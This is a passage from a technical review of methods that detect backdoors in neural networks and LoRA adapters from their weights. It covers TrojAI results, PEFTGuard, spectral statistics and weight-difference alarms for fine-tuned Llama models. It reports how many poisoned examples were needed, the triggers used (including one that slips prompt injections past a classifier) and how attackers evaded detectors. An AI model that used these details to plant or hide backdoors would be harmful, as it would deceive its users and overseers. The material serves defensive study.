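1. It subtracts the weights of the pre-trained model from which the models were fine-tuned, if there is one, and rescales each tensor (each layer's block of weights) by its standard deviation.
2. It trains a small classifier on each tensor alone and keeps the 25 tensors that work best on models held out from training. Without this step, a table of 20 million word weights could crowd out a more informative layer with only 64.
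3. Within those tensors, it calculates how well each weight separates the two groups by itself, and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5. A weight with an AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because the classifier can give it a negative coefficient.

Without subtracting the reference model, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in TrojAI's first object-detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in question answering. The subtraction probably helps because it changes the rescaling. The standard deviation of the differences reflects how far fine-tuning moved the weights, while that of the raw weights mostly reflects the pre-trained model. Subtraction alone would not help a linear classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount.

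The search for informative weights can also select weights that differ between clean and backdoored models only by chance. Suppose there are 12 clean and 12 backdoored reference models, each with 100 million weights, and none of the weights is related to the backdoor. The chance that a given weight is higher in every backdoored model than in every clean one, or lower in every one, is 1 in 1,352,078. About 74 weights should then separate the two groups perfectly by chance, and they would not help classify a new model. With 25 models in each group, the expected number is practically zero. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training models, although some architectures needed only a few.

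With enough suitable models, this simple method matched or beat more specialised detectors. Its standard version had an AUC of 0.99 on image classification in round 11, compared with 0.96 for the best competing entry. On reinforcement learning, it scored 1.00 in round 14 but only 0.89 in round 16, where another team's detector scored 1.00.

### The arbitrary order of neurons

Comparing weights by position makes sense only if each position has the same role in every model. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first with input weights (5, 1) and output weight 7, and the second with input weights (2, 3) and output weight 4. Swapping the neurons with their weights gives a network that behaves identically, but a detector that reads the first weight gets 5 from one version and 2 from the other. A layer with ten neurons has more than 3.6 million such arrangements, and training from random weights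 is equally likely to produce any of them.

Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest. Both versions of the small layer then give 1, 2, 3, 5. The detector compares the smallest weight in one model with the smallest in another, and so on up the list.

Sorting also discards information. A layer with rows (5, 3) and (2, 1) has the same sorted list as the original layer but computes something different. Singular values distinguish the two layers, since they are about 5.8 and 2.2 for the original, whichever order its rows are in, and about 6.2 and 0.2 for the new one. But Huster and colleagues tried other representations that ignore the order of neurons, including some based on singular vectors, and none reliably worked better than sorting.

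They also tested sorting on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition with attacks designed to evade detection. Its organisers had trained these networks from random weights, whereas the round 11 networks all came from pre-trained models.

| Networks | Starting weights | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
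| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German road signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuned networks keep the pre-trained model's arrangement of neurons, so their neurons are already aligned and sorting only discards useful information. In the question-answering round, sorting reduced the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

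The pattern has exceptions. On the official test models for round 11, the detector scored 0.99 with or without sorting. Huster and colleagues do not explain why this differs from the losses in the table. The reinforcement-learning models in round 14 also started from random weights, yet the detector perfectly separated the poisoned models from the clean ones without sorting. A defender with reference models can try both versions and keep the one that works better on held-out models.

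A team from the research institute SRI International worked on the same problem by designing detectors whose output does not depend on the order of the neurons. Reese and colleagues report that on the first malware round, a version that used histograms of the weights and eigenvalues had an AUC of 0.67, and one that used the raw weights had 0.80. The second result suggests that a detector can learn useful features that the histograms leave out, but both were well below the 0.99 from ICSI's statistics. Using the raw weights also took so much memory that a graphics card with 24 gigabytes could not process ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights.

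### When the next model comes from somewhere else

Linear weight classification failed in round 13, where the seven versions that Huster and colleagues tried had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56. The standard version had scored 0.96 on object detection in round 10. In round 13, the test models differed from the training models in their triggers and distribution. ICSI's statistics reached an AUC of 0.75, and the only method above 0.8 used trigger inversion.

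New triggers alone do not always cause such a failure. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to classify pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a faint watermark. They trained their detector on clean networks and one type of backdoor, then tested it on other clean networks and the other type. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. However, the clean networks all came from the same training process, so the experiment did not test the detector on an unfamiliar kind of clean model.

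A defender who downloads a model usually has to compare it with reference models that were trained differently. The publisher may have used a different dataset, training length or learning rate. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors worked well despite changes in architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of training passes. The finding covers several types of detector, but it is especially relevant to weight-based detectors because these settings also affect the weights of clean models.

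### Matrix factorisation and models of normal weights

Other teams have changed how they summarise the weights. In *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, Hossain and Oates (2022) compress each layer to 2,000 numbers and apply independent vector analysis, a method from brain imaging for finding hidden sources shared across datasets. A random forest then classifies the model from those sources. On 50 test networks for handwritten digits, the AUC was 0.91 ± 0.06. This was a fairly easy test, because the same trigger, a white patch, made every backdoored network classify a 0 as a 9. On TrojAI's first object-detection round, the AUC was 0.89, below the 0.96 from linear classification.

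*An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (Unnervik and Marcel, 2022) fits a Gaussian mixture model, a combination of many bell curves, to the last-layer weights of clean networks only. It then flags any network whose weights are improbable under that model. The method was fitted to 18 clean face-recognition networks and had an AUC of 1.0 on a test set of 12 clean and 22 backdoored ones.

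Unnervik and Marcel's backdoors let one chosen person pass as another, a narrow kind of attack that might escape the test of Fields and colleagues. But their method needs the clean part of the training data and enough computing power to train a set of clean networks on it. The backdoored networks were also easier to distinguish than they might be in practice. They fine-tuned only two layers, including the one they examined, and their training gave extra weight to the two people involved in each backdoor. If the clean networks had no such weighting, the detector may have detected the weighting as well as the backdoor.

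### Larger models

ICSI's detector was less accurate on larger models when the dataset and type of trigger were held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor across more weights. Many tiny changes can then add up to a strong response to the trigger, while a small model needs larger changes to individual weights. Spare capacity may matter more than size alone. If a model needs all its weights for a difficult task, a backdoor should disturb them more visibly than it would in a huge model with an easy task.

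They warn that the experiment cannot isolate this effect. A larger model also gives the detector more features, so it needs more reference models to avoid learning from coincidences, as in the example of the 74 lucky weights. The larger networks also had different designs, and backdoors may be easier to see in ResNet networks than in older VGG networks, whatever their size.

If the main problem is a shortage of reference models, training more of them should help a defender, although this becomes very expensive for large models. If the backdoor's trace really becomes fainter, even a large collection of reference models may not be enough. The noise calculation in the previous section is consistent with either explanation.

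### Language models and weak backdoors

Most of the language models in these tests were much smaller than today's chat models. TrojAI's round 9 combined three language tasks with three architectures, and Huster and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each of the nine combinations. Each classifier had only about 23 models to train on, and many performed poorly. Adding the round's published test models gave the team about four times as many examples. Every classifier then had an AUC of at least 0.6 on the remaining models, and the average was 0.77.

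The shortage of reference models was therefore only part of the problem. On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks, detection worked better for two simpler models, DistilBERT and Electra, than for RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues take this as support for the idea that spare capacity hides backdoors.

TrojAI's first round on large language models, round 19, used fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues give no weight-analysis score for this round. Detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC on its test models, but where the report names the method behind a perfect score, that method is trigger inversion, which runs the model. High TrojAI scores on language models therefore don't necessarily show that a defender can find the backdoor in the weights.

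All these tests used backdoors that worked reliably, because TrojAI's organisers left out models whose triggers often failed. But an attacker might be satisfied with a trigger that works only some of the time, particularly if many people use the model. The evaluation team later ran the existing detectors on the rejected models to see whether such backdoors are harder to detect.

In the question-answering round, a backdoor had to score at least 0.75 to be accepted, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the model's answers to triggered questions match the attacker's. Rejected backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, but the detectors found them almost as easily, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. This comparison covers every team's entries, including both detectors that run the model and detectors that examine its weights.

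The results for large language models were less reassuring. The evaluation team tested the four perfect detectors on 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95 percent of the time. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than random guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. Their backdoors were also failed attempts at strong ones, so the results may not show how well the detectors would find backdoors that an attacker had deliberately made weak to keep them hidden.

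## Testing LoRA adapters from their weights

A LoRA adapter is the easiest kind of model to test for a backdoor from its weights. Its file contains the weight difference, so the defender doesn't need to subtract a base model. Adapters also take little compute to train, so a research team can make hundreds of reference models. Three studies have tested weight-based detectors on adapters, with conflicting results. In two, the detector classified nearly every adapter correctly. In the third, a simpler statistic separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance on one with 7 billion.

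The studies examine different parts of the model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part has four weight matrices (query, key, value and output), and the feed-forward part has three in the models most relevant here. An adapter can change any or all of these matrices.

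### Singular values from two thin matrices

An adapter's change to one matrix is the product BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If the rank is 1, B is a column and A is a row. The only non-zero singular value of BA is then the length of the column times the length of the row. With the column (3, 4) and the row (0, 2), this value is 5 × 2 = 10.

At higher ranks the columns of B usually overlap in direction, so their lengths are not enough. A standard procedure called QR decomposition deals with the overlap. It writes B as Q₁R₁, where the columns of Q₁ are perpendicular and have length 1, and R₁ is a small square matrix. Doing the same for A turned on its side gives Q₂R₂, and then

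BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ.

Q₁ and Q₂ change directions but not lengths, so BA has the same non-zero singular values as the core matrix R₁R₂ᵀ. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the core has 256 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the full product. Of the statistics defined earlier, only kurtosis depends on the individual entries of BA.

The defender should measure the product BA rather than B or A alone. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the adapter's behaviour unchanged, but it changes any statistic that compares the sizes of the two matrices.

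### PEFTGuard

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to recognise backdoored adapters. The detector computes BA for the query and value matrices in every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B this makes 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers. A convolutional layer, the kind used in image recognition, condenses them, and a few ordinary layers then classify the adapter as clean or backdoored. The detector doesn't run the language model. It also doesn't calculate singular values, so its success is evidence that backdoors leave a trace in the weights, but not that the trace is specifically in the spectrum.

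The team trained and released 13,300 adapters. Most of their experiments used 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters, 400 of them for training the detector and 100 for testing it. Poisoned examples made up 5 percent of the backdoored adapters' training data. The detector's accuracy was between 98 and 100 percent for every attack on Llama-2-7B and for all seven base models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. Trained on only 100 adapters, the detector still reached 97 percent.

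Detection was much less accurate on kinds of trigger that were absent from the training data. Sun and colleagues compared four kinds in a news-classification task: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a grammatical structure and a biblical style. They trained a detector on one kind and tested it on another. Accuracy was below 65 percent in eleven of the twelve combinations, and exactly 50 percent in six of those. The exception was a detector trained on the grammatical trigger, which classified 95 percent of the style-trigger tests correctly.

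The AUC in these twelve tests ranged from 0.66 to 0.99, much better than the accuracy. The detector trained on the fixed sentence had an AUC of 0.965 on the style trigger but an accuracy of only 64 percent. It ranked most backdoored adapters above most clean ones, but its threshold was poorly chosen. The clean adapters were the same in every test, so the detector was probably missing backdoored adapters rather than flagging clean ones. If so, a defender could improve it by using the scores of clean adapters to choose a lower threshold, without needing examples of the new attack.

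As another remedy, the team trained detectors on three kinds of trigger at once, with an objective that groups similar adapters together, and averaged the weights of three of them. Accuracy on the fourth kind then rose to between 90 and 95 percent.

In another transfer test, the team applied a detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters to adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. The AUC was 0.000, which means that every backdoored adapter scored lower than every clean one. The two groups therefore differed consistently, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector had learned.

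Those AdaLoRA backdoors had an average attack success rate of only 11 percent, yet a detector trained on AdaLoRA adapters identified them with 100 percent accuracy. It may have detected the effects of training on the poisoned dataset, whether or not the adapter had learned a reliable backdoor. A cautious defender might want to reject such an adapter anyway, but the result makes it harder to interpret the detector's high scores as measurements of backdoors.

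The detector was more robust to changes in rank. Most of the adapters had rank 256, far above the 8 or 16 in the examples so far, but a detector trained on those was still 98.7 percent accurate on adapters of rank 8. The product BA has the same dimensions at any rank, so the detector can be applied to it without modification. A base model with matrices of a different size requires a new detector.

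Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains a copy of the detector and then adjusts the adapter's weights until the copy classifies it as clean. With one setting, 65 percent of the altered adapters also escaped the original detector. Their average clean accuracy stayed at 97.1 percent, and their attack success rate fell from 99.9 to 79.1 percent. With a stronger setting, all of them escaped, but the trigger worked only 45.5 percent of the time. The team describes this as a considerable loss for the attacker. At the weaker setting, though, the trigger still works about four times in five, and the attacker has a good chance of avoiding detection.

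### Five statistics from each attention matrix

*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), the first version of *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describes a much smaller detector that uses the statistics from the earlier section on spectra. The detector adds together an adapter's changes to the four attention matrices, then calculates the sum's top singular value, Frobenius norm, concentration, spectral entropy and kurtosis. It compares each statistic with its average in 400 clean adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, and a logistic regression combines the five comparisons into one score.

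This version classified 97 of 100 test adapters correctly. It flagged 48 of the 50 backdoored adapters and one of the 50 clean ones. Kurtosis and concentration together received about 80 percent of the weight in the score, while the top singular value received less than 6 percent.

The paper's worked example can't describe a real adapter. It gives a top singular value of 8.5, a concentration of 0.92 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3. The first two figures imply that the singular values add up to about 9.2, but the Frobenius norm can't exceed that sum. Readers therefore can't use the example to check how the detector works, though the error doesn't invalidate the test results.

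In the revised version, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues keep the four attention matrices separate. Adding them can hide a backdoor, because a term in the query matrix may partly cancel a similar term of opposite sign in the key matrix. The detector now uses 20 numbers, five for each matrix, and again combines them with a logistic regression.

The team tested the new detector on adapters for three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For each family, they calibrated it on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. The poisoning rate was between 1 and 5 percent. The detector classified every test adapter correctly.

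The top singular value alone would have been a poor detector, with an AUC of only 0.62 to 0.65, even though a dominant direction is the most obvious mark that a simple rule from trigger to response might leave. The best single statistic differed between model families, as did the matrices the logistic regression relied on most: value in Qwen, query and value in Gemma, and a combination of query, output and key in Llama. These rankings are only rough, because several of the five statistics measure similar things and the regression can divide the weight among them in different ways.

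In a separate comparison of 2,104 adapters, the base model affected the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did. The team averaged each of the five statistics for every adapter and measured how similar the adapters' averages were, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean similarity was 0.32 between adapters for the same base model and −0.15 between adapters for different base models. A defender therefore needs new reference adapters, both clean and backdoored, for each model family.

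### Reading the payload from the top direction

A flag is more useful if the defender can also find out what the backdoor does. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested whether they could read the payload from the weights of their Llama adapters. They took the output direction for the top singular value of the change to the output matrix and converted it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Then they recorded the position of the first payload-related token (a variant of "HACK") among the 20 highest-scoring tokens, or 21 if there was none.

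| Adapters | Average position of the first payload token |
|---|---|
| Clean | 21.0 |
| 1% poisoned | 20.4 |
| 3% poisoned | 9.6 |
| 5% poisoned | 4.8 |

At 5 percent poisoning, the payload often appeared near the top of the list. At 1 percent, the list was almost always as uninformative as a clean adapter's. The detector must therefore succeed at low poisoning rates by using weaker signs spread over several statistics and matrices, which show that an adapter is unusual but not what it does.

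### How far the perfect score reaches

Each of these adapters changed only layer 21, where the backdoor was easy to see. In preliminary tests, the team scored how well they could tell clean and backdoored adapters apart, combining several measures into one number from 0 to 1. The score was 0.79 at layer 21, 0.74 at layer 27 and only 0.07 at layer 9. Changing the rank mattered less, with scores of 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. An attacker who controls the training can choose which layers to change as well as the data, and can spread the backdoor over many layers.

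Differences in training data may also have made the backdoored adapters easier to detect. The paper lists eight datasets for the clean adapters, including mathematics problems, programming tasks and general instructions, but doesn't name a dataset for the backdoored ones. If the two groups were trained on different material, the logistic regression could have separated them by subject. Training a clean adapter on the same data as each backdoored one, without the poison, would rule this out.

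The researchers assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to evade it. They expect that a more determined attacker could spread the change across more singular directions or matrices, which would probably make the backdoor less reliable, but they didn't test this. Fifty clean test adapters per family are too few to establish a very low false positive rate, because the true rate could be as high as about 6 percent even if none of the 50 were flagged.

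### How much poison a small adapter needs

Travis Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a preprint from May 2026, avoids mismatched training data. All its adapters learned from the same 546 examples to classify a user's message as harmless or as a prompt injection, an attempt to smuggle in unauthorised instructions. The backdoored adapters' training data also included a few injection attempts that began by citing a numbered internet standard (an RFC) and were labelled "benign". Someone who knew this trigger could then get malicious messages past the classifier.

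These adapters had rank 16 and changed all seven matrices in each layer. Lelle trained them for two sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The table shows the share of triggered injections that the adapter classified as benign.

| Poisoned examples | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

The figures for 15 and 20 poisoned examples on the smaller model and for 5, 10 and 15 on the larger one are averages over three random seeds. The others each come from a single adapter. Results near the middle of the range varied widely. With five poisoned examples, the three adapters for the larger model had success rates of 3, 15 and 58 percent.

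The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples, as in several experiments described earlier. Accuracy on ordinary messages stayed between about 94 and 98 percent at both sizes.

### A norm that stops working at 7 billion parameters

Lelle looked for the backdoor in the size of the weight changes. For each of an adapter's 196 matrices, he divided the Frobenius norm by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical size of one entry. Of the 19 summary statistics he tried, the best was the standard deviation of these sizes, which is high when an adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

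On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this number was higher in all 30 backdoored adapters than in any of the four clean ones, for an AUC of 1.00. Calculating it took less than a second on an ordinary processor. But the lowest backdoored value, 1.062 × 10⁻⁴, was only about 1 percent above the highest clean value, 1.052 × 10⁻⁴.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, with 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters, the AUC of the same statistic fell to about 0.65. None of the other 18 statistics had an AUC above 0.70.

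The next table shows why by comparing the change caused by the poison with the natural variation among clean adapters, both in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Model | Average rise in backdoored adapters | Standard deviation of clean adapters | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 7 billion | 0.53 | 2.1 | 0.26 |

The signal became about nine times weaker and the noise roughly doubled. Most of the noise came from the random seed. All the adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with one seed had values between 57.3 and 60.0, whatever the amount of poisoned data, while all those trained with another seed had values between 62.3 and 64.2. A backdoored adapter from the first group therefore looks less suspicious than a clean one from the second.

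Lelle attributes this variation to the adapter's random starting weights. But in his experiments the seed also set the order of the training examples and, in backdoored adapters, which injection attempts he copied to make the poison. Changing the seed changed all three together, so the runs can't show which matters most.

The backdoored adapters for the smaller model were trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples, while most of those for the larger model were trained on 3 to 15. Some of the larger model's adapters barely had a backdoor to find. This makes comparing the AUCs somewhat unfair, but it can't explain the whole decline. With exactly 15 poisoned examples, the statistic rose by 3.6 on the smaller model, where the trigger worked 31 percent of the time. On the larger model, the trigger worked 96 percent of the time, yet the average statistic didn't rise at all.

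A matrix's norm is a poor way to detect a small addition to it. If a matrix has norm 1 and the backdoor adds a term of size 0.2 that doesn't overlap with the rest, the norm rises to √(1 + 0.04), or about 1.02, an increase of only 2 percent. In the smaller Qwen model, the norms of the three feed-forward matrices were on average 1.9 to 2.9 percent higher in backdoored adapters, a difference that a change of seed can easily cause.

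Lelle concludes that the backdoor is not concentrated in a few dominant singular directions, because the measures of concentration he tried had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64 on the smaller model. The low AUC of the top singular value in the other study is consistent with this. But the shape of the spectrum did contain some information about the backdoor, since the average spectral entropy of the feed-forward matrices had an AUC of 0.92, with lower values in backdoored adapters.

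### Another family and other ranks

Lelle repeated the test on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, using three clean adapters and three trained with 25 poisoned examples. The statistic that had worked on the smaller Qwen model had an AUC of 0.56. The average norm across all matrices and three other statistics each had an AUC of 1.00.

With only six adapters, this is weak evidence. A statistic unrelated to the backdoor has a 1 in 10 chance of perfectly separating three clean adapters from three backdoored ones, in either direction. Among 19 such statistics, we would expect about two to do so by luck. Four statistics separated the adapters perfectly, but three of them are averages of norms and tend to rise and fall together.

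Rank affected both the attack and the detector. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 25 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 53 percent at rank 8 and 100 percent at ranks 16 and 32. The original statistic separated clean from backdoored adapters at all three ranks, but each rank needed its own threshold. The rank-16 threshold flagged no adapters at rank 8 and all of them, clean or backdoored, at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's file, but would need clean reference adapters for each rank.

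Lelle set each threshold at the highest value among the clean adapters for that model and rank, of which there were only three or four. If a fifth clean adapter came from the same training process as the first four, it would have a 1 in 5 chance of having the highest value of the five. A threshold set from four adapters therefore has an expected false positive rate of 20 percent, even though it flags none of those four.

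### A behavioural test that carried over

Lelle also tested the adapters by running them. He put each of about 20 phrases in front of known injection attempts and counted how often the adapter classified the result as benign. A phrase that got a benign result much more often than the average phrase suggested a trigger. He set the threshold for this gap at 0.025 on the smaller Qwen model and applied it unchanged to the other two. The test flagged all six backdoored adapters he tested on the larger Qwen model and all three on Llama, and cleared the one clean adapter for each.

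The test worked partly because its phrases included other citations of internet standards. The smaller Qwen model had learned to react to "RFC" in general. In an adapter with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs triggered the backdoor 96 percent of the time, while similarly worded citations of other technical authorities triggered it 17 percent of the time. When Lelle removed every RFC phrase, the test still had an AUC of 0.91 but missed five of the 30 backdoored adapters.

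The Llama adapters instead learned from the same poisoned examples to react to the trigger's first word, "per", and almost any phrase that began with it could set them off. In the two adapters with the strongest backdoors, even a nonsense phrase starting with "perfunctory" worked at least 85 percent of the time, apparently because the model splits that word into tokens, the first of which is "per". These backdoors were easy to find because several of the test phrases happened to begin with "per".

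A second trigger, worded like an administrator's override, worked in 67 to 90 percent of attempts on the smaller Qwen model. Unlike the first trigger, it did not happen to resemble other test phrases. When the test phrases did not include the trigger or close variants of it, the test could not distinguish the three backdoored adapters from a clean one. The gaps were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 for the backdoored adapters and 0.029 for the clean adapter.

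With the full set of phrases, that clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the 0.025 threshold, so the test would have flagged it. Lelle had chosen the threshold using a smaller set, which may have contributed to the difference. Even so, false positives like this are to be expected from a threshold based on four adapters. The behavioural test transfers between models better than the norm does, but it depends on guessing the right kind of trigger and knowing which change in behaviour the attacker wants.

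### How both studies can be right

The perfect score that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reported is consistent with the failure on the larger Qwen model, because the two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the results.

One difference is that the backdoor in the first study had to fit into one layer, where the detector examined all four attention matrices, while the backdoor in the second could spread across 196 matrices. Suppose a backdoor needs a total effect of 1 and each matrix contributes equally. Each contribution is then 0.25 with four matrices and about 0.005 with 196. If the seed causes independent random variation of the same size in every matrix, averaging over all 196 removes some of it, but the signal-to-noise ratio is still lower than with four by a factor of √(196/4) = 7. This simplified calculation shows why single-layer adapters could make detection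 much easier.

To locate the backdoor in an adapter for the smaller Qwen model, Lelle replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced attack success from 73 to 3 percent. Replacing the outputs of the value matrix, which is part of attention, never brought it below 47 percent. If an adapter changes both attention and feed-forward matrices, a detector that looks only at the attention matrices might therefore miss the most important part of a backdoor.

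The detectors also used very different amounts of information. A logistic regression with 20 inputs and 500 calibration adapters can learn which combinations of statistics change with a backdoor and which change with the seed. Suppose a new seed raises the norms of two matrices by the same amount, but a backdoor raises only one of them. The difference between the norms is then a reliable sign of a backdoor, even though neither norm is reliable alone. Lelle tried one simple combination of this kind, the ratio of attention norms to feed-forward norms, but its AUC on the larger model was only 0.53. He had four clean adapters, too few to train a more flexible detector with any confidence.

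Model size alone is an unlikely explanation. Sun and colleagues detected backdoors in adapters that changed every layer of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained their detector on hundreds of examples, and it used every entry of the weight changes it examined. Size may still make the trace harder to find, as the visibility threshold for larger matrices suggests, and a single norm may then not be enough to detect it.

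Finally, the first study may have succeeded partly because its clean and backdoored adapters were trained on different data, whereas Lelle kept the training data the same for both.

### An experiment to decide between the explanations

A direct comparison would require training several hundred pairs of adapters for one 7-billion-parameter model. Both adapters in a pair would share the same clean data and random seed, but only one would also be trained on poisoned examples. Half the pairs would change only the attention matrices of a single layer, and the other half would change every matrix in every layer. Researchers would then apply both the 20-number detector and the single norm to all the adapters, reserving some seeds and datasets for testing only.

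If the 20-number detector found the backdoors in the single-layer adapters but not in the others, the spread of the backdoor would probably explain the conflicting results. If it found them in both while the norm failed, the choice of statistics and the number of reference adapters would matter more. If it failed on both, its earlier success probably depended on differences in the training data or on the smaller base models. Repeating the experiment on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters would help separate these two explanations.

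Lelle proposes some of the same steps, including statistics that combine several matrices and comparisons with clean adapters trained from many seeds. It would take less work to start by calculating the five spectral statistics for the adapters that Sun and colleagues have already released.

None of the three studies tested adapters from a public hub. Such adapters differ in rank, layers, training data and length of training all at once, and a difference in rank alone made one of the thresholds useless. Nobody has a reliable list of which uploaded adapters are clean, so researchers could not directly measure a detector's accuracy on them. But they could download a varied collection, train one copy of each adapter further on clean data and another on the same data plus poisoned examples, and test whether a detector can tell the copies apart. The share of unmodified adapters it flagged would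 give a first indication of its false alarm rate.

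## Comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base

If the base of a fully fine-tuned model is public, a defender can also inspect the difference between the two models' weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B available for download in July 2025. They developed a method for such models that finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most.

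Before release, a defender can inspect these directions to find out what the fine-tuning taught the model. While the model is running, its operator can also flag inputs that move its activations unusually far along one of them. This monitoring catches a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

### The directions that fine-tuning added

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. Two matrices in each layer write to this stream, one at the end of the attention part and one at the end of the feed-forward part. For each of them, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base version from the fine-tuned version and split the difference into rank-1 terms:

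ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When activity inside the layer matches the pattern v, the fine-tuned model adds an extra amount of the direction u to the stream, in proportion to the singular value σ. The adapter detectors based on spectral statistics use the sizes of the singular values as evidence. This comparison uses them only to select the top 20 directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

This step requires no training data and no trigger. If the backdoor left a strong term in the weights, its direction should be among those kept. The defender doesn't know which direction that is, so the alarm monitors all of them.

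### Setting the alarm

While the model runs, the program computes the cosine between each token's activations and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. Suppose the cosine with one direction stays between −0.12 and 0.15 over thousands of ordinary conversations. If a token in a new prompt reaches 0.40, the program flags the prompt. It then widens the range to include 0.40, so it might flag the same trigger only once, and the operator has to investigate the first flag.

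The false positive rate falls as the program processes more conversations. Suppose it has processed n − 1 ordinary conversations and the next one is also ordinary. Each of the n is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new one sets a record high with probability 1/n, and a record low with the same probability. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n.

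Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three, so t is 29 × 40 = 1,160. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 5 percent, or 10 percent counting their separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens. The measured rates were below 1 percent. The bound adds up the directions' risks as if no two ever raised an alarm together, but one unusual conversation can fall outside many ranges at once. The calculation also assumes that future conversations resemble past ones. On prompts from a different collection of chats, the rate for one model was 1.3 percent.

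In one backdoored model, the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a defender who kept just the top direction would have missed it. Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for the direction of greatest variation in the model's activations, much as Tran and colleagues did with images. That direction separated the triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included 10. The weight difference doesn't depend on how many triggered prompts the defender has collected.

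### How often the alarm caught the trigger

Every backdoor tested made a version of Llama 2 7B comply with harmful requests. Zhong and Raghunathan did the full fine-tuning themselves and used LoRA and reinforcement-learning models made by other researchers. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that set off the alarm before the model began its answer and by the end of it.

| Training method | Trigger | Before the answer | By the end | False positive rate |
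|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | Phrase giving the year | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Phrase naming a company | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
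| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's summary reports 93 to 100 percent, which leaves out the 67 percent in the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figure to two of the three trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the ranges. But common words can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained a similar model with three rare words, the alarm caught 53 percent of the prompts before the answer and still only 70 percent by the end.

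The quality of the backdoor training also affected the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, full fine-tuning on a small, inconsistent dataset produced models that wrote incoherent text. For those models, the alarm flagged 56 to 99 percent of triggered prompts by the end of the answer, depending on the type of trigger.

The alarm can go off before the backdoor works well. In the fully fine-tuned models with a one-word or two-word trigger, it flagged every triggered prompt after 100 training steps, although the triggers didn't reliably change the answer until around step 250. The alarm therefore detects that the model has learned to treat the trigger differently from other text.

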